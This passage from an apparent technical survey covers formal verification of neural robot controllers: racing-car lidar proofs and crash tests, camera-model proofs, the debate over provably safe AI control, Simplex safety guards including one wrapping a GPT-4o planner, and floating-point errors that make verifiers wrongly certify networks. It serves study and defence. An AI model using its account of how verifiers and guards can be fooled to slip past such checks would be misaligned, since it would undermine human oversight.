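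Random runs can also support a guarantee about the probability of failure. If n independent runs contain no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A million runs without a failure would therefore support a claim that fewer than about three starts in a million fail, but only for starts drawn in the same way and run in the same simulator.

In the small example, suppose an engineer claims that all starts with |x| < 2.501 return to zero. The claim is false because starts with |x| between 2.5 and 2.501 drift away. But these make up only 0.04% of the starts, so 1,000 random runs have a 67% chance of including none of them. A test with no failures supports the true statement that, with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of random starts fail, but it doesn't show that the whole region is safe. An opponent or a steady wind could also push the robot into the failing 0.04%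 repeatedly.

Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for a single new run. As Wan and colleagues describe it, engineers run a predictor on cases with known outcomes, record its errors, and use a high quantile of those errors as a safety margin for later predictions. Suppose a trained model predicts how close a robot will come to an obstacle. Engineers record how much the model overestimated this distance in each of 99 runs, and the 95th smallest value is 8 cm. If the model predicts 20 cm for the next run, they claim that the robot will stay at least 12 cm away. Claims made this way are correct with a probability of at least 95%, provided the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

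The 95% is an average over all kinds of runs. If 5% of the runs take place on a wet floor, the guarantee would still hold even if the claim failed on every one of them. The wording should therefore include the probability, the population of runs and the quantity, as in "for runs drawn like the 99 recorded ones, the distance is at least the corrected prediction with at least 95% probability". If the robot moves to a different building, engineers need new recordings.

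### How far this is from camera-driven robots

The convergence proofs described here cover systems with at most eight dimensions and controllers with at most a few dozen units. Yang et al. and Shi et al. both name the number of dimensions as a limit of their methods. Halving a box once in every direction produces 64 parts in six dimensions, 256 in eight, and more than 10¹⁵ in fifty.

Other kinds of proof can handle larger systems. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train a controller together with a region, bounded by flat faces, that the system provably never leaves once inside. Their method scaled to more than 50 state dimensions in two examples because it needs only a simple check of signs. Staying in a region is a weaker property than convergence.

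A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so splitting boxes of images in the same way is infeasible. Verifiers work on large image classifiers, but there they usually check small changes around one given image, whereas a Lyapunov proof has to cover every state in a region. A plant model for a camera-driven robot would also have to describe which image the camera produces in each state, including shadows, reflections and unexpected objects. For the lidar drone, one short formula described the sensor's output in each state. Yang and colleagues leave images to future work.

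Vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are even further from having such proofs. They often have billions of parameters, compared with 177 in Ledesma Martin and Pauli's controllers. A Lyapunov function also needs a target state, and an instruction like "tidy the table" doesn't define one. If a company describes such a robot as formally verified, the proof most likely covers a smaller component or a simplified model.

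## A racing car verified in a model and tested on a track

A proof about a model of a robot does not show how often the real robot behaves like the model. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Case Study* with a small racing car. They trained neural networks to steer it round a corner, tried to prove that each network would keep the car clear of the walls, and then drove the real car through a corridor with the same dimensions.

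The car is an F1/10, a tenth-scale vehicle from an autonomous racing competition. It can reach 40 mph, but the researchers held the throttle constant, which limited it to about 2.4 m/s, and the networks controlled only the steering. The car's only sensor is a lidar with 1,081 laser rays spread over 270°. The networks received 21, 41 or 61 of these rays.

### The models and the training

The plant model's four state variables are the car's two position coordinates, its speed and its heading. In the model, the car always moves in the direction its wheels steer it, without sliding sideways.

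The sensor model uses plain geometry to calculate, from the car's position and heading, which wall each ray meets and how far away that point is. Rays almost parallel to a wall make this hard to analyse because a small turn of the car changes their readings a lot. If a wall is 1 m to the side, turning the car by one degree changes the reading of a ray perpendicular to the wall by less than a millimetre, but changes that of a ray meeting the wall at 15° by about 27 cm.

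The networks learned by trial and error in a simulator built from these two models. A network earned 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for crashing. On straight sections it also lost points for sharp steering, because smooth controllers are easier to verify. The researchers trained six 21-ray networks with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3, a refinement of DDPG.

### What the proof covered

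The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor and drives for seven seconds, which takes it round one corner. The specification requires that it never come within 0.3 m of a wall.

The team used Verisig to combine the network and the plant into one set of differential equations, and a second program to calculate the reachable states. When the car's position is uncertain, a ray near the corner might hit either of two walls, and the second program has to follow both possibilities separately. To keep the uncertainty small, the researchers cut the starting range into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm and tried to verify each one. Where that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm.

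Ten of the twelve 21-ray networks passed. One 41-ray network passed on 98 of its 100 pieces, and the researchers stopped verification of the other two pieces after 24 hours. They could not verify the larger 41-ray network or either of the 61-ray networks, so a full scan of 1,081 rays was far beyond what they could verify.

Each piece took 1.1 to 6.4 hours on average, for a total of 53 to 466 processor-hours per 21-ray network. Most of that time went into the car and its sensor, and only 8% to 20% went into the network.

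### 240 runs in a real corridor

The corridor contained reflective surfaces, which can deflect a laser ray so that the lidar registers open space where there is a wall. The researchers therefore tested each 21-ray network ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with the corridor unchanged. The study's preprint, *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), lists the outcome for every network. Seven of the twelve networks had passed verification at the time of the preprint. The table totals the runs in which the car hit no wall.

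| Networks | Surfaces covered | Corridor unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

The car crashed 11 times with the surfaces covered and 44 times with them uncovered. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance" when there are few reflections. The first column supports a weaker conclusion, because verified networks were safe in 91% of runs and networks that Verisig had failed to verify were safe in 90%. This is no evidence against the proofs, since a network can be safe even if Verisig fails to verify it. But the experiment can't show that verified networks drive better than unverified ones.

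In the unchanged corridor, a network's safety depended far more on its training algorithm than on whether it had been verified. The verified networks look slightly better only because five of the seven were trained with TD3. Among the DDPG networks, the four unverified ones were safe in 20 of 40 runs and the two verified ones in 2 of 20, with one verified network crashing in all ten of its runs.

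The size of the pieces gave some warning of this. The two verified DDPG networks needed pieces of 0.2 cm, and the researchers point out that smaller pieces suggest that a network overreacts to small changes in its input. The five verified TD3 networks passed with 0.5 cm pieces and were safe in 45 of 50 runs, a difference that the word "verified" alone does not show.

### The assumption that failed

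In the five-part form, the claim is that a given network (A) keeps the car at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds (P) from any start in the 20 cm range (X). The claim holds if the car moves as the plant model predicts, the corridor has the stated dimensions, and every ray returns the distance to the nearest wall (M). Reachability analysis (T) established the claim.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in both versions of the corridor to lidar faults, which break the assumption about the rays. They don't blame any crash on the plant model or the corridor's dimensions. If a faulty scan shows open space, the controller may steer towards it. The preprint includes only one faulty scan from each version, so readers can't check the cause of every crash.

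A simulation supports the explanation. The team removed five rays around the corner and ran four of the networks again. The two DDPG networks stayed safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, and the two TD3 networks in 75% and 83%. On the real car, the same networks had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 runs. The team then tried and failed to train a network that could handle missing rays.

The physical test was also more lenient than the specification. A run counted as safe if the car didn't touch a wall, so a car that passed 5 cm from one would have violated the specification and still been recorded as a success. Ten runs are too few to establish a low crash rate, because even a network that never crashed in them could have a true crash rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

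### Adding sensor errors to the model

Some of the same researchers next extended the proof to more corridors. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) verified a controller for any track made up of five kinds of segment. The car was simulated, so the result widens the conditions X but does not address the reflections.

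Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, looked at the sensor instead. They trained six new networks and simulated 50,000 runs of each with three lidar models. One was almost ideal, one had five random rays missing for the whole run, and one was a neural network trained on recordings from the real car. They defined the safety margin as the car's smallest distance from a wall minus the required distance, and calculated the margin that each controller keeps in 90% of runs.

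With the ideal lidar, all six controllers exceeded the required distance by 4 to 9 cm. They fell short of it by 3 to 16 cm with missing rays and by 5 to 12 cm with the learned lidar. The controller that ranked first with the ideal lidar ranked last with the more realistic learned one, and the fifth-ranked controller moved up to first. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls such a reversal between a simulator and the real car a "performance flip" and recommends that researchers report it, along with the delays in the car's computer.

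Cleaveland and colleagues also proved that a result from one model can be carried over to another, because the shortfall in the second model is at most the shortfall in the first plus the distance by which the two models' runs drift apart. For the missing-ray and learned lidars, this bound was 0.8 to 2.0 m, which is correct but too loose to rule out a crash. The measured shortfalls were at most 12 cm.

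Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, included the reflections in the model they verified. They trained a classifier on 115 recorded runs of the real car to predict which rays a reflection would corrupt at each position. The model replaces the readings from those rays with the lidar's maximum range. They also trained a small network, a denoiser, to restore the correct readings before they reach the controller. With the reflections modeled and the denoiser in place, Verisig proved that one of the 2019 TD3 controllers gets round the corner from any starting position in the 20 cm range. The work took about 2.8 years of processor time, spread over many cores.

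This proof replaces "every ray is correct" with "rays fail as the classifier predicts", which is much closer to the real corridor. The new assumption still has gaps:

- The classifier used in the proof got every ray right in only 87% of scans. A larger one reached 100%, but the team had to choose a size that Verisig could handle.
- For some scans, the controller's steering under the modelled readings differed from its steering under the real ones by the full 30° range, although the average error was small.
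- The team had so few recordings that they used all of them for training and kept none for a separate test.
- They did not drive the real car with the denoiser, and name this as future work.

A verification claim can also become overstated when others repeat it. Waite and colleagues describe the four controllers they borrowed as "pre-verified", but the 2020 study lists two of them as unfinished. One of those two had crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged corridor.

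Another approach is to measure the gap on hardware. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) compares a robot's real motion with the simulator's prediction, adds the difference to the model as uncertainty, and verifies the controller on this wider model. The wider model contains the real motion only with high probability, so the final claim is statistical.

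Mismatches can also arise before any hardware is involved. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a highway car collision-free in a formal model. While doing so, they found that the written specification they had received was inconsistent with the simulator supplied with it.

### When the sensor is a camera

No simple formula describes what a camera will see, so Sydney Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images. Their example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A perception network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a simple formula turns these two numbers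 into a steering angle.

The perception network receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, so a verifier would have to cover a region of a 128-dimensional space. It would also need a definition of which images look like a runway. The image generator solves both problems. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. When its output feeds directly into the perception network, the two form a single network with four inputs.

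The verifier then divides the possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, it calculates the range of steering angles that any generated image could cause, then uses that range to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. Sydney Katz and colleagues used this method to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centre within a few seconds.

The proof uses the real perception network, so it covers the network's mistakes, but only on images the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 images of one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. The proof therefore doesn't cover a wet runway or a parked vehicle unless the generator happens to produce equivalent images. The team measured how close the generator can come to each training image. This helps show whether the generator has left out part of its training data, but it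 can't reveal conditions the data never contained.

The method also required simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, and that the team replaced its first generator with a smaller imitation that the verifier could analyse. For scenes with a simple shape, geometry can replace a trained generator. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), for example, uses the laws of perspective to calculate how a runway looks from a landing aircraft.

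More recent generators make the assumptions easier to state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained one whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. An engineer can then say which conditions the proof covers, instead of giving a range of numbers with no clear meaning. On an emergency-braking benchmark with colour images, for which nobody had previously reported a result, their procedure "resolved" over 80% of the possible starting states, meaning that it reached a verdict on them. Resolved states include those from which the modelled car fails, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of starts are safe. The generator learned from simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues write that the guarantee carries over to a real system only as far as the model is faithful.

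### The dispute over guarantees about the physical world

Some AI safety researchers want to rely on proofs of this kind for far more powerful systems. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". People could then define limits on what an AI system may do and require a proof that each proposed action respects them. They would only have to check the proof, so the system itself could remain as inscrutable as a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make such proofs routine and call this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence.

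*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework. It has a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The verifier may bound the probability of harm instead of guaranteeing that harm is impossible. The framework also includes checks while the system is running.

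Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. His main example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its code, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of Mars missions' failure risk to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so on these figures flawless software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

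He adds that a model also needs accurate data about the current state of the world, which may be harder to obtain than the model. The recipient of a proof also cannot easily tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports verified software, but says that the biological models some proposals need are far beyond current science.

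In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro answered that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems so that proofs are possible. This is a good reply to arguments from worst-case difficulty, such as Young's argument in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of self-verification are computationally intractable. It is a weaker reply to Dickson, whose objection concerns a system's surroundings, which engineers often can't redesign. Another reader objected that Dickson had made the task look harder than it is, since proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require a simulation of the human body.

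The racing car supports Dickson's main point. Its environment consisted of a few straight walls with known dimensions, yet the model still left out the reflections that caused dozens of crashes. The researchers learned how much they mattered only by driving the car.

But the case also supports Omohundro's reply. Once the team knew about the reflections, it could cover the surfaces to make the corridor fit the model better, which raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 91%. Waite and colleagues later revised the model itself to match the surroundings. However, lidar faults still caused crashes in the covered corridor, and nobody has tested the later proof on the car.

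Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantees are explicitly relative to a world model, so the crashes don't contradict them. But the crashes show how much such guarantees depend on the evidence for the model. Dickson says he would find the proposals much more reasonable if they promised only rough estimates of failure rates. A probability bound offers more than that only if someone justifies a limit on the model's error. Cleaveland and colleagues tried to do this for the racing car, but their limits were wider than the car's distance from the wall, and their comparison was between two simulated sensors, with no real one.

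## A verified safety guard around an unverified controller

Proofs about a complete learned controller have so far covered small networks in simple surroundings. An engineer who wants to use a larger controller can leave it unverified and instead verify a safety guard, a small component that overrides the controller when the robot nears a safety limit. The proof only has to cover the guard and what happens after it takes over, so the main controller can be a huge neural network or a language model. The underwater vehicle's governor is a guard of this kind.

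### When the guard has to act

Most such guards follow the Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted controller does the robot's job, a simple safe controller can bring the robot out of danger, and a switch selects which of them is in command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an approach that puts most of the verification work into the safe controller and the switch, so that engineers can certify a system even when no current method can verify its untrusted controller. According to *S3A* (2012), Simplex has made remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics safer.

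The switch must act while the safe controller can still help. A state is recoverable if the safe controller, starting from there, keeps the robot in recoverable states forever, and none of these states is unsafe. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives the switching condition from this definition. Before the untrusted controller's next command takes effect, the switch hands control to the safe controller if either of these could happen:

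- The robot enters an unsafe state at some moment during the next control period.
- The robot is in an unrecoverable state at the end of that period.

If the robot starts in a recoverable state, it stays safe. In each period, either the command passes both checks, so the robot ends the period in a recoverable state, or the safe controller takes over and keeps the robot in a recoverable state. The next period therefore also starts from a recoverable state, and the same argument applies. The argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller works.

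For the braking robot, the safe controller is full braking, and a state is recoverable if the distance exceeds v²/2b. At a constant 1 m/s, the switch may let the robot keep driving only if the distance exceeds the 0.45 m given earlier. A switch that ignores the proposed command must allow for the worst possible one. If the controller could command an acceleration of 1 m/s², the required distance rises to 0.58 m, as calculated earlier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut of this kind, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change in one time step.

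Real robots rarely have such a simple formula. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching logic can be no better than engineers' description of the recoverable region. If they overestimate the region's size, the guard acts too late, and if they underestimate it, the guard interrupts the robot needlessly.

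The switch also needs a rule for when to hand control back to the unverified controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so only after the safe controller has stabilised the system. Without such a rule, a robot that has just stopped in front of a wall could immediately switch back to the controller that was driving it towards the wall.

### A robot that must stop 5 cm from an obstacle

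*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a guard built for the Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheeled robot, with inspections at a UK nuclear site in mind. The robot navigates with standard packages from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software. These packages estimate its position and plan its path using probabilistic methods, which can occasionally produce unsafe movements.

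An earlier hazard analysis had produced the requirement that the robot must keep a safe distance from obstacles. The team made this more specific by requiring the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

A Java program reads the lidar and reports "too close" if the smallest reading is below 0.05 m. The report goes to an agent program written in Gwendolen, a language that describes decisions in terms of beliefs and plans. The agent's only plan is to send a stop signal and add "stopped" to its beliefs when it receives "too close". An override program normally passes velocity commands from the navigation software to the motors, but replaces them with zero after a stop signal.

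To get a formula that a tool can check, the team used FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. They entered the requirement as "whenever too_close agilex_agent shall (eventually) satisfy stopped", and FRET produced

G(too_close → F stopped).

G means "at all times" and F means "now or at some later time". The team then checked the agent with AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, and confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped.

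### "Eventually" instead of "immediately"

Under the requirement, the robot must stop immediately, but the formula sets no time limit. FRET can express time limits, but AJPF cannot check them, so Benjumea and colleagues used FRET's default, "eventually". They acknowledge this and leave real-time checks to future work.

Suppose the robot has the brakes from the earlier example, which take effect after 0.2 s and then slow it by 2 m/s every second. At 1 m/s, it covers the last 5 cm in 0.05 s, before the brakes take effect, so it hits the obstacle at full speed and comes to rest against it. This satisfies the formula, because the robot eventually stops. With these brakes, a 5 cm threshold prevents a collision only at speeds below 0.2 m/s.

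The formula sets no time limit, so no test could show that a robot violates it. If a recording ends with the robot still moving, the robot might have stopped a minute later. A test can show that a robot exceeds a limit such as "within 0.2 s", and an engineer can combine that limit with the robot's top speed and braking power to calculate a sufficient stopping distance.

The formula also concerns the agent's beliefs, and the agent's plan adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the stop signal, without measuring the robot's speed. The proof would succeed even if the motors did not respond to the signal. This proof nearly restates the program, as does the proof that the braking code commands "brake" below 0.4 m.

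The result may even be vacuous. For the check, the team replaced the lidar with a small program that supplies the agent's beliefs at random. The published excerpt supplies "stopped" but never "too close". If the full program doesn't supply "too close" either, the condition never occurs and the formula holds for any agent, including one with no plan at all. An engineer can test this by using the model checker to try to prove that the agent never believes "too close". If that proof succeeds, the original result gives no assurance about the agent's behavior.

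A separate proof covers the override program. The program is written in Python, so the team modeled it in Dafny and proved that the model outputs zero velocity while a stop request is active and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. In this model, a stop signal only sets a flag, and the model sends the zero command when the next velocity command arrives from the navigation software. If that software froze after sending "forward", the model would never send the zero command. The Python program may handle this case better, but the proof does not show this.

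The evidence about timing comes from tests. In a simulated nuclear store, the guard intervened so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software to keep its paths away from obstacles. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, the team moved obstacles before and during the missions, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. These tests, unlike the model checking, are evidence that the guard works at the speeds and with the obstacles the team used.

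### Parts that the guard shares with the controller

Benjumea and colleagues write that the guard and the main system should be independent in a final deployment. In their prototype, both run on the same computer and use the same lidar. The guard is written in a different language and runs outside ROS, so a programming mistake in the navigation software is unlikely to recur in the guard. But a reflective surface like those in the racing car's corridor could keep the lidar from detecting a wall, and the guard would then fail at the same time as the navigation software.

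Running the guard on the same computer as the main controller is a similar weakness. The Simplex argument requires the switch and the safe controller to run in every control period. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the main controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the guard leaves the robot unprotected. *S3A* describes one remedy, which is to move the switch and the safe controller to a separate programmable chip.

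Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a hardware cut-off would be enough for a rule as simple as "stop at 5 cm". They chose an agent because they want later versions to do things that simple hardware cannot, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

### A radiation guard and a model with a clock

FORGE translates Java into RoboChart, a notation that can represent time. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) used RoboChart to model a guard for a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The scenario is illustrative, and they report no tests on a robot.

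The guard has three modes. In Patrol mode, the robot drives at full speed. If the radiation exceeds a first threshold, the guard switches to Caution mode and slows the robot. Above a second threshold, it switches to Emergency Retrieval, in which the robot halts and waits for someone to collect it. In the last two modes, the guard ignores commands from the operator and the navigation software.

The model checker FDR4 showed that the guard never deadlocks and is deterministic, meaning that the same events always leave it with the same choices. Both results hold with and without time in the model. The timed version had 209 states and 624 transitions, few enough to explore completely.

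Neither result establishes how quickly the robot slows down. A separate specification requires the right speed command to follow each radiation reading, but the published version is marked "untimed". It compares only the order of events, so a guard that received a critical reading and then did nothing would also satisfy it. Freedom from deadlock rules this out, because the guard must offer some next event and the specification allows only the right speed command. The command could still come after any delay, and a model with a clock would help only if the specification contained a time limit. Abeywickrama and colleagues write that the guard complies with deadlines for changing modes, but they print timed results only for deadlock and determinism.

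They also built a model in PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They assumed, for example, a 2% chance of a critical reading at each new location. They describe one property as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers Emergency Retrieval, but the printed formula requires a critical reading and Emergency Retrieval to occur together at some point with probability 1. That is false for any mission without critical readings, even if the guard works perfectly.

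The printed PRISM model also lets the robot drive on before the guard reacts. After a critical reading in Patrol mode, the next step can be either the guard's change of mode or the drive to the next location, and PRISM picks one at random. If the drive comes first, a new reading replaces the critical one, so the modelled robot can complete its mission without ever stopping for critical radiation. A specification like "the guard changes mode before the robot moves again" would expose this problem.

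### A guard for a robot commanded by a language model

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard between a robot and GPT-4o. The language model receives the robot's position, the lidar readings and the distance to the goal, and returns speeds and turning rates for the next three to five steps.

When an obstacle is within a set distance, the guard calculates all positions the robot could reach by following this plan. If any of them overlaps the obstacle, the guard adjusts the commands to move the reachable positions away from it. If the guard finds no safe version within one time step, the robot carries out its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The proof has the same structure as the one for Simplex. The robot starts with a safe plan, and at every step it either gets a new one or keeps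 the old one.

Hafez and colleagues used 600 recorded steps of the robot's motion in an empty environment, rather than a plant model, to calculate the reachable positions for the guard. Suppose the recordings show that the robot moves 3 cm per step at 0.3 m/s and 4 cm at 0.4 m/s. For 0.35 m/s, the guard can estimate about 3.5 cm and add a safety margin. The margin depends on how far apart the recorded cases are and how sharply the robot's response can change between them.

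The team estimated that sharpness from the same recordings. In noise-free data, the steepest change between recorded points may be less than the true maximum but never more, so the margin could be too small. The proof therefore assumes that the recordings are sufficient and that the resulting limits still hold when the robot is in use. A wet floor could violate this assumption, as it did the one about braking power. Working from data removes the need to write equations, but the guarantee still depends on the robot behaving as it did when the recordings were made.

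The theorem also assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot senses all of them instantly. In the simulations, the lidar had one ray every 5°. At a distance of 1 m, neighbouring rays are almost 9 cm apart, so a chair leg could fit between them.

A simulated TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot, had no collisions in any of the reported settings. Each check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. An alternative guard that looked only one step ahead had to keep the robot 0.5 m from obstacles instead of 0.1 m, and still allowed some collisions. The guard was also tested on a JetRacer, a small physical car, which reached its goal without hitting the boxes in its way. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked the car's exact position, an advantage a delivery robot wouldn't have.

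### Checking the model while the robot runs

All these guards rely on a description of the robot, either equations or recordings. Platzer (2019) points out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that renaming the file for a verified model of a bouncing ball to "car.kyx" doesn't make any car safer, even though the proof still succeeds.

ModelPlex, a method built into the prover KeYmaera X, addresses this by deriving run-time checks from a verified model, along with a proof that the checks are correct. One check tests whether the model allows the controller's latest decision. If it doesn't, a safe fallback replaces the decision, as in Simplex. The other check, on the plant, tests whether the model allows the change from the previous measurements to the current ones.

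For the braking robot at 1 m/s, the first check would accept "drive" only above 0.45 m. The second would require the speed to fall by at least 0.2 m/s every tenth of a second once the brakes have taken effect. As long as both checks pass and the measurements are accurate, the proof covers what the real robot is doing. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to uncertain measurements.

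Platzer's bouncing-ball model would fail the second kind of check at the first bounce. It assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, which made the proof simpler, but any real ball does lose speed.

A failed check means that the proof no longer applies to the robot. The fallback may still be the best option, but its safety proof relies on the same model. On the wet floor, the check fails only after the robot starts braking, which is too late. Braking earlier on the same floor, with more room to stop, would have helped, so an engineer could have the robot test its brakes at the start of each shift.

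ModelPlex produces checks as formulas over real numbers with infinite precision, which a computer can't process exactly. VeriPhy turns them into machine code and proves at each step that the translation preserves their meaning, including the effects of rounding. The resulting guard checks and corrects the commands of a separate, unverified controller and reports when the plant deviates from the model. This proof goes further than the one for Safe-ROS's override program, which covers only a Dafny model of the Python code.

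*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) applied VeriPhy to ground robots. Its specification covers how the robot follows a series of waypoints, but whoever chooses the waypoints must account for obstacles. If the planner places a waypoint behind a wall, the robot can drive into the wall even though the guard works as proved.

### What a guard cannot promise

The table sets out the evidence for the three guards from 2025.

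| Guard | What the proofs show | Tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjumea and colleagues | After "too close", the agent eventually believes it has stopped; a model of the override program gives stop requests priority | Simulation and a laboratory robot | No time limit, and a possibly vacuous proof |
| Abeywickrama and colleagues | The modelled guard is deterministic and never deadlocks | None on a robot | No published proof of a deadline |
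| Hafez and colleagues | The robot avoids all obstacles if the assumptions hold | Simulation and a small car in a laboratory | Recorded data must represent later use |

None of these proofs shows that the robot will do its job. Hafez and colleagues found that GPT-4o's plans depended on the wording of the prompt and sometimes failed altogether. When a plan fails, the guard can still keep the robot away from the boxes but can't get it to the goal.

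A guard can also respond only to hazards it can sense, so one that relies on lidar cannot respond to radiation. A hazard it can sense may still appear too late for it to act. If a person steps out 20 cm in front of a robot moving at 1 m/s, the state is unrecoverable, and the Simplex argument no longer applies because it requires the robot to start in a recoverable state.

Some robots have no simple safe action. A ground robot can usually stop, but a drone that switches off its motors falls. Benjumea and colleagues point out that even a stopped robot isn't necessarily safe if it is near a hazard. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' scenario, the robot halts where it has just measured critical radiation, and someone then has to retrieve it.

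For the braking robot, an accurate claim would be: "Whatever the main controller commands, the guard stops the robot before it hits any stationary obstacle that the sensor detects more than 0.45 m ahead. This assumes the speed never exceeds 1 m/s, the brakes deliver 2 m/s² of deceleration within 0.2 s, the distance readings are accurate, and the guard runs in every control period."

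## Verification tools that returned wrong answers

VeriPhy's proofs account for rounding, but many neural-network verifiers ignore it, including Reluplex, as Katz and colleagues acknowledged. Verifiers also have bugs, like the one that skipped 47% of the box in Wu and colleagues' aircraft proof. Either problem can make a tool report "holds" for a false specification. Anyone can expose a wrong counterexample by running the network on it, but a "holds" result alone provides no input to test.

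### A sum that depends on its order

If a calculator that keeps four significant digits works out 10,000 + 1 − 10,000 from left to right, it rounds 10,001 to 10,000 and returns 0. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it returns 1.

Computers round in the same way but keep more digits. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Near 10²⁰, neighbouring numbers in this format are 16,384 apart, so 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 comes out as 2020.

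A unit in a neural network may add up hundreds of weighted inputs, in an order that the software chooses for speed. The rounding errors are normally tiny, but they matter when a decision depends on the sign of the sum. Suppose a robot brakes whenever a network's output is positive. If the exact output is 0.00000001, rounding can push it to zero or below, and the robot won't brake. A proof over real numbers that the robot brakes would still be correct, but it would not cover the rounded computation that the robot uses.

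### Inputs at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for wrong answers from MIPVerify, a tool that turns verification into an optimisation problem for a commercial solver. They used it on image classifiers. The specification was that the classifier's answer stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a set amount.

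They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove the specification. Then they used the solver to find the permitted variation that came closest to changing the network's answer, and altered its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried this on 64 images with each of five routines for running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a permitted image that changed the answer, although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. One fast routine with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

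Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images for which the specification was almost false, so their result isn't an error rate for everyday images. A robot rarely faces an opponent who can tune its sensor readings to seven digits. But if an engineer enlarges a certified region until the proof only just succeeds, the condition may hold by a tiny margin at some states.

Requiring a margin helps in practice, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing unless someone has also calculated how large the rounding error can get. CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, uses looser bounds, which acted as a margin on the 32 darkened images of digits, and it could not prove the specification for any of them. But on a network that Jia and Rinard designed to expose rounding error, CROWN reported "holds" and they found counterexamples with all five routines.

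### A network built to fool its verifier

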